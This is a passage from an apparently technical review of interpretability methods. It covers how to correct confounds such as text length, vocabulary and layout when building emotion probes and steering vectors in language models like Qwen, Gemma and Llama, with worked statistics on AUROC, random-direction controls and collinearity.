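| Khan and colleagues: accuracy of sentiment probes on tweets, 0.5B model | 88.7% | 88.0% |
| The same, 3B model | 90.7% | 90.1% |
| Hollowell: correlation with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Hollowell: correlation with human ratings of arousal | 0.62 | 0.67 |

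In Gemma, the projection removed 18% of the variance in the vectors and changed the correlations only slightly, much as Sofroniew and colleagues had found in Claude. In the Qwen models, it changed the emotion scores greatly. At the layers Khan and colleagues chose for their main tests, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text. The 50% rule therefore removed exactly one direction there, as would any threshold from 30% to 70%.

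Removing a single noisy direction can raise the AUROC considerably. Suppose v is (1, 0.5), and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first dimension and 10 in the second. The AUROC is only 0.57, because the second dimension adds far more noise than information. Removing that dimension raises the AUROC to 0.76.

This also means that a higher AUROC after projection isn't evidence that the researcher has removed a confound. A confound helps to separate the conditions in data like the training set, so removing it should lower the AUROC there. Removing noise should raise the AUROC, as happened in the Qwen models. The sentiment probes in the table didn't improve, probably because they are logistic regressions on all eight emotion scores and can learn to cancel noise that the scores share.

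The correction did help with steering. Khan and colleagues steered with the average of the four pleasant emotions minus the average of the four unpleasant ones. In the 3B model, at the highest strength, the raw vector shifted the model's preference for "positive" over "negative" as the label for a tweet by 0.28 on a log-probability scale, and the corrected one shifted it by 1.21. The strongest of 50 random directions shifted it by 0.59, more than the raw vector did.

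Differences in vocabulary remain after the projection. Hollowell repeated the whole procedure on the model's token vectors before the first layer, where each story is just an average of its tokens, without any context. Even after the projection, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine of 0.96 there, compared with 0.99 at the main layer. The pattern of similarities among all 171 emotions also closely resembled the one at the main layer. The main layer still represents more than words. The correlation with arousal ratings was just 0.18 before the first layer, so the model must have derived most of the arousal information from context.

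Hollowell also searched 47,274 ordinary documents for the token with the highest reading on each corrected vector. For 90 of the 171 vectors (53%), that token was a number, a punctuation mark, white space or a function word such as "the". Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit, which was part of a placeholder for a person's name. These peaks aren't necessarily errors, because random directions peaked on such tokens even more often (66%) and a model may store the emotion of a passage at a neutral token. But they make the token with the highest reading a poor guide to what a vector represents, even after the correction.

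### Controls for the removal itself

If a probe's AUROC falls after a researcher removes the length direction, the probe may have relied on length, or the removal may have erased some information about the attitude. The score can also fall simply because the removal changed the activations a lot.

Khan and colleagues measured this last effect by removing the emotion directions from the two Qwen models. Removing all seven dimensions spanned by the eight raw emotion vectors lowered accuracy on the sentiment of tweets by 9.3 and 9.7 percentage points, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by only 0.8 and 0.5. But the emotion dimensions also contained much more of the activation, 4.7% and 8.1% of its squared length compared with 0.8% and 0.4% for the random ones. When Khan and colleagues removed only as much of the emotion component as would match the size of the random change, accuracy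 fell by 2.4 and 1.1 points more than with random removal. On film reviews, this difference was about 0.6 points and not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

A researcher who removes a length direction can use the same control. The corrected probe is also worth scoring on a stress-test set where length is constant or reversed. If the correction worked, the AUROC should be about the same there as on the ordinary test set.

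### Pairing similar activations before subtracting

Another approach works on the activations before averaging them. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) take one activation for every token in the two sets of texts, then pair each activation from the first set with the most similar one from the second, by cosine similarity, within batches of 512. An activation reflects both its token and the context, so if the paired activations come from similar tokens, subtracting one from the other should leave mostly the difference in context.

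They then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences, a small network that learns to rebuild each difference from about four of 16 directions. Language models describe the effect of steering with each direction and select those that are relevant, consistent and distinct.

One contrast compared medical answers with general ones and the other compared unsafe answers with safe ones, so neither was an attitude. To measure whether a direction represents a single concept, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered with it on 128 instructions, had a language model name the concept that steering added each time, and calculated how similar the names were. The selected directions had a higher average similarity than the plain difference vector in seven of eight combinations of model, layer and dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the difference vector for medical text scored 0.14 at the later layer, and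 the four selected directions averaged 0.41.

One of those four was frequent use of the word "patients", and another was references to research studies. The method can therefore reveal a surface feature in a difference vector that the researcher hadn't thought to measure, and the researcher can then project that direction out. Hiramatsu and colleagues projected refusal directions out of the vector for unsafe answers, which changed the effect of steering considerably at the earlier of two layers but little at the later one.

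Some of the higher similarity comes from the selection, which favours consistent directions. Randomly chosen differences that passed the same selection also beat the plain difference vector in five of seven cases. The autoencoder still did better than random choice in six of the seven, and 36 of its directions passed, compared with 13 for random choice. Singular value decomposition, a simpler method related to PCA, gave similar scores but different concepts. All these alternatives keep the pairing, so comparing them doesn't show how much the pairing contributes.

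Hiramatsu and colleagues allow several activations to share a partner, so some activations from the second set count several times and others not at all. This can change the difference of means, which one-to-one pairing would leave unchanged. The effect is similar to histogram matching, except that the researcher matches on the whole activation instead of on length. Matching on the whole activation is also a weakness when studying attitudes. The neutral activation most similar to a fearful one may be similar partly because it is a little fearful too, and then the pairing shrinks the attitude gap along with the surface differences.

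### When the feature and the condition coincide

All of these corrections need some texts in which the surface feature and the attitude come apart. Suppose that every fearful scenario is an email and every neutral one is a chat message. The difference vector is then u + d, the attitude plus the layout. For any vector z at all,

u + d = (u + z) + (d − z)

so the data fit equally well with u + z as the attitude and d − z as the layout. A regression can't choose between these answers, although some software will report one without a warning. LEACE removes the whole difference vector, because the layout difference and the condition difference are now the same thing.

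A surface feature that almost coincides with the condition causes nearly as much trouble as one that coincides exactly. If their correlation is r, the standard error of the regression's attitude estimate is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be with uncorrelated data of the same size. This factor is 2.3 for a correlation of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99, where a researcher would need about 50 times as many texts to get the same precision.

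Adding a few texts helps far more here than using a more sophisticated correction. With 20 neutral emails and 20 neutral chat messages, the researcher can measure the layout difference d separately from fear and subtract it from u + d. This assumes that layout has the same effect in fearful texts, and checking this also requires some fearful chat messages.
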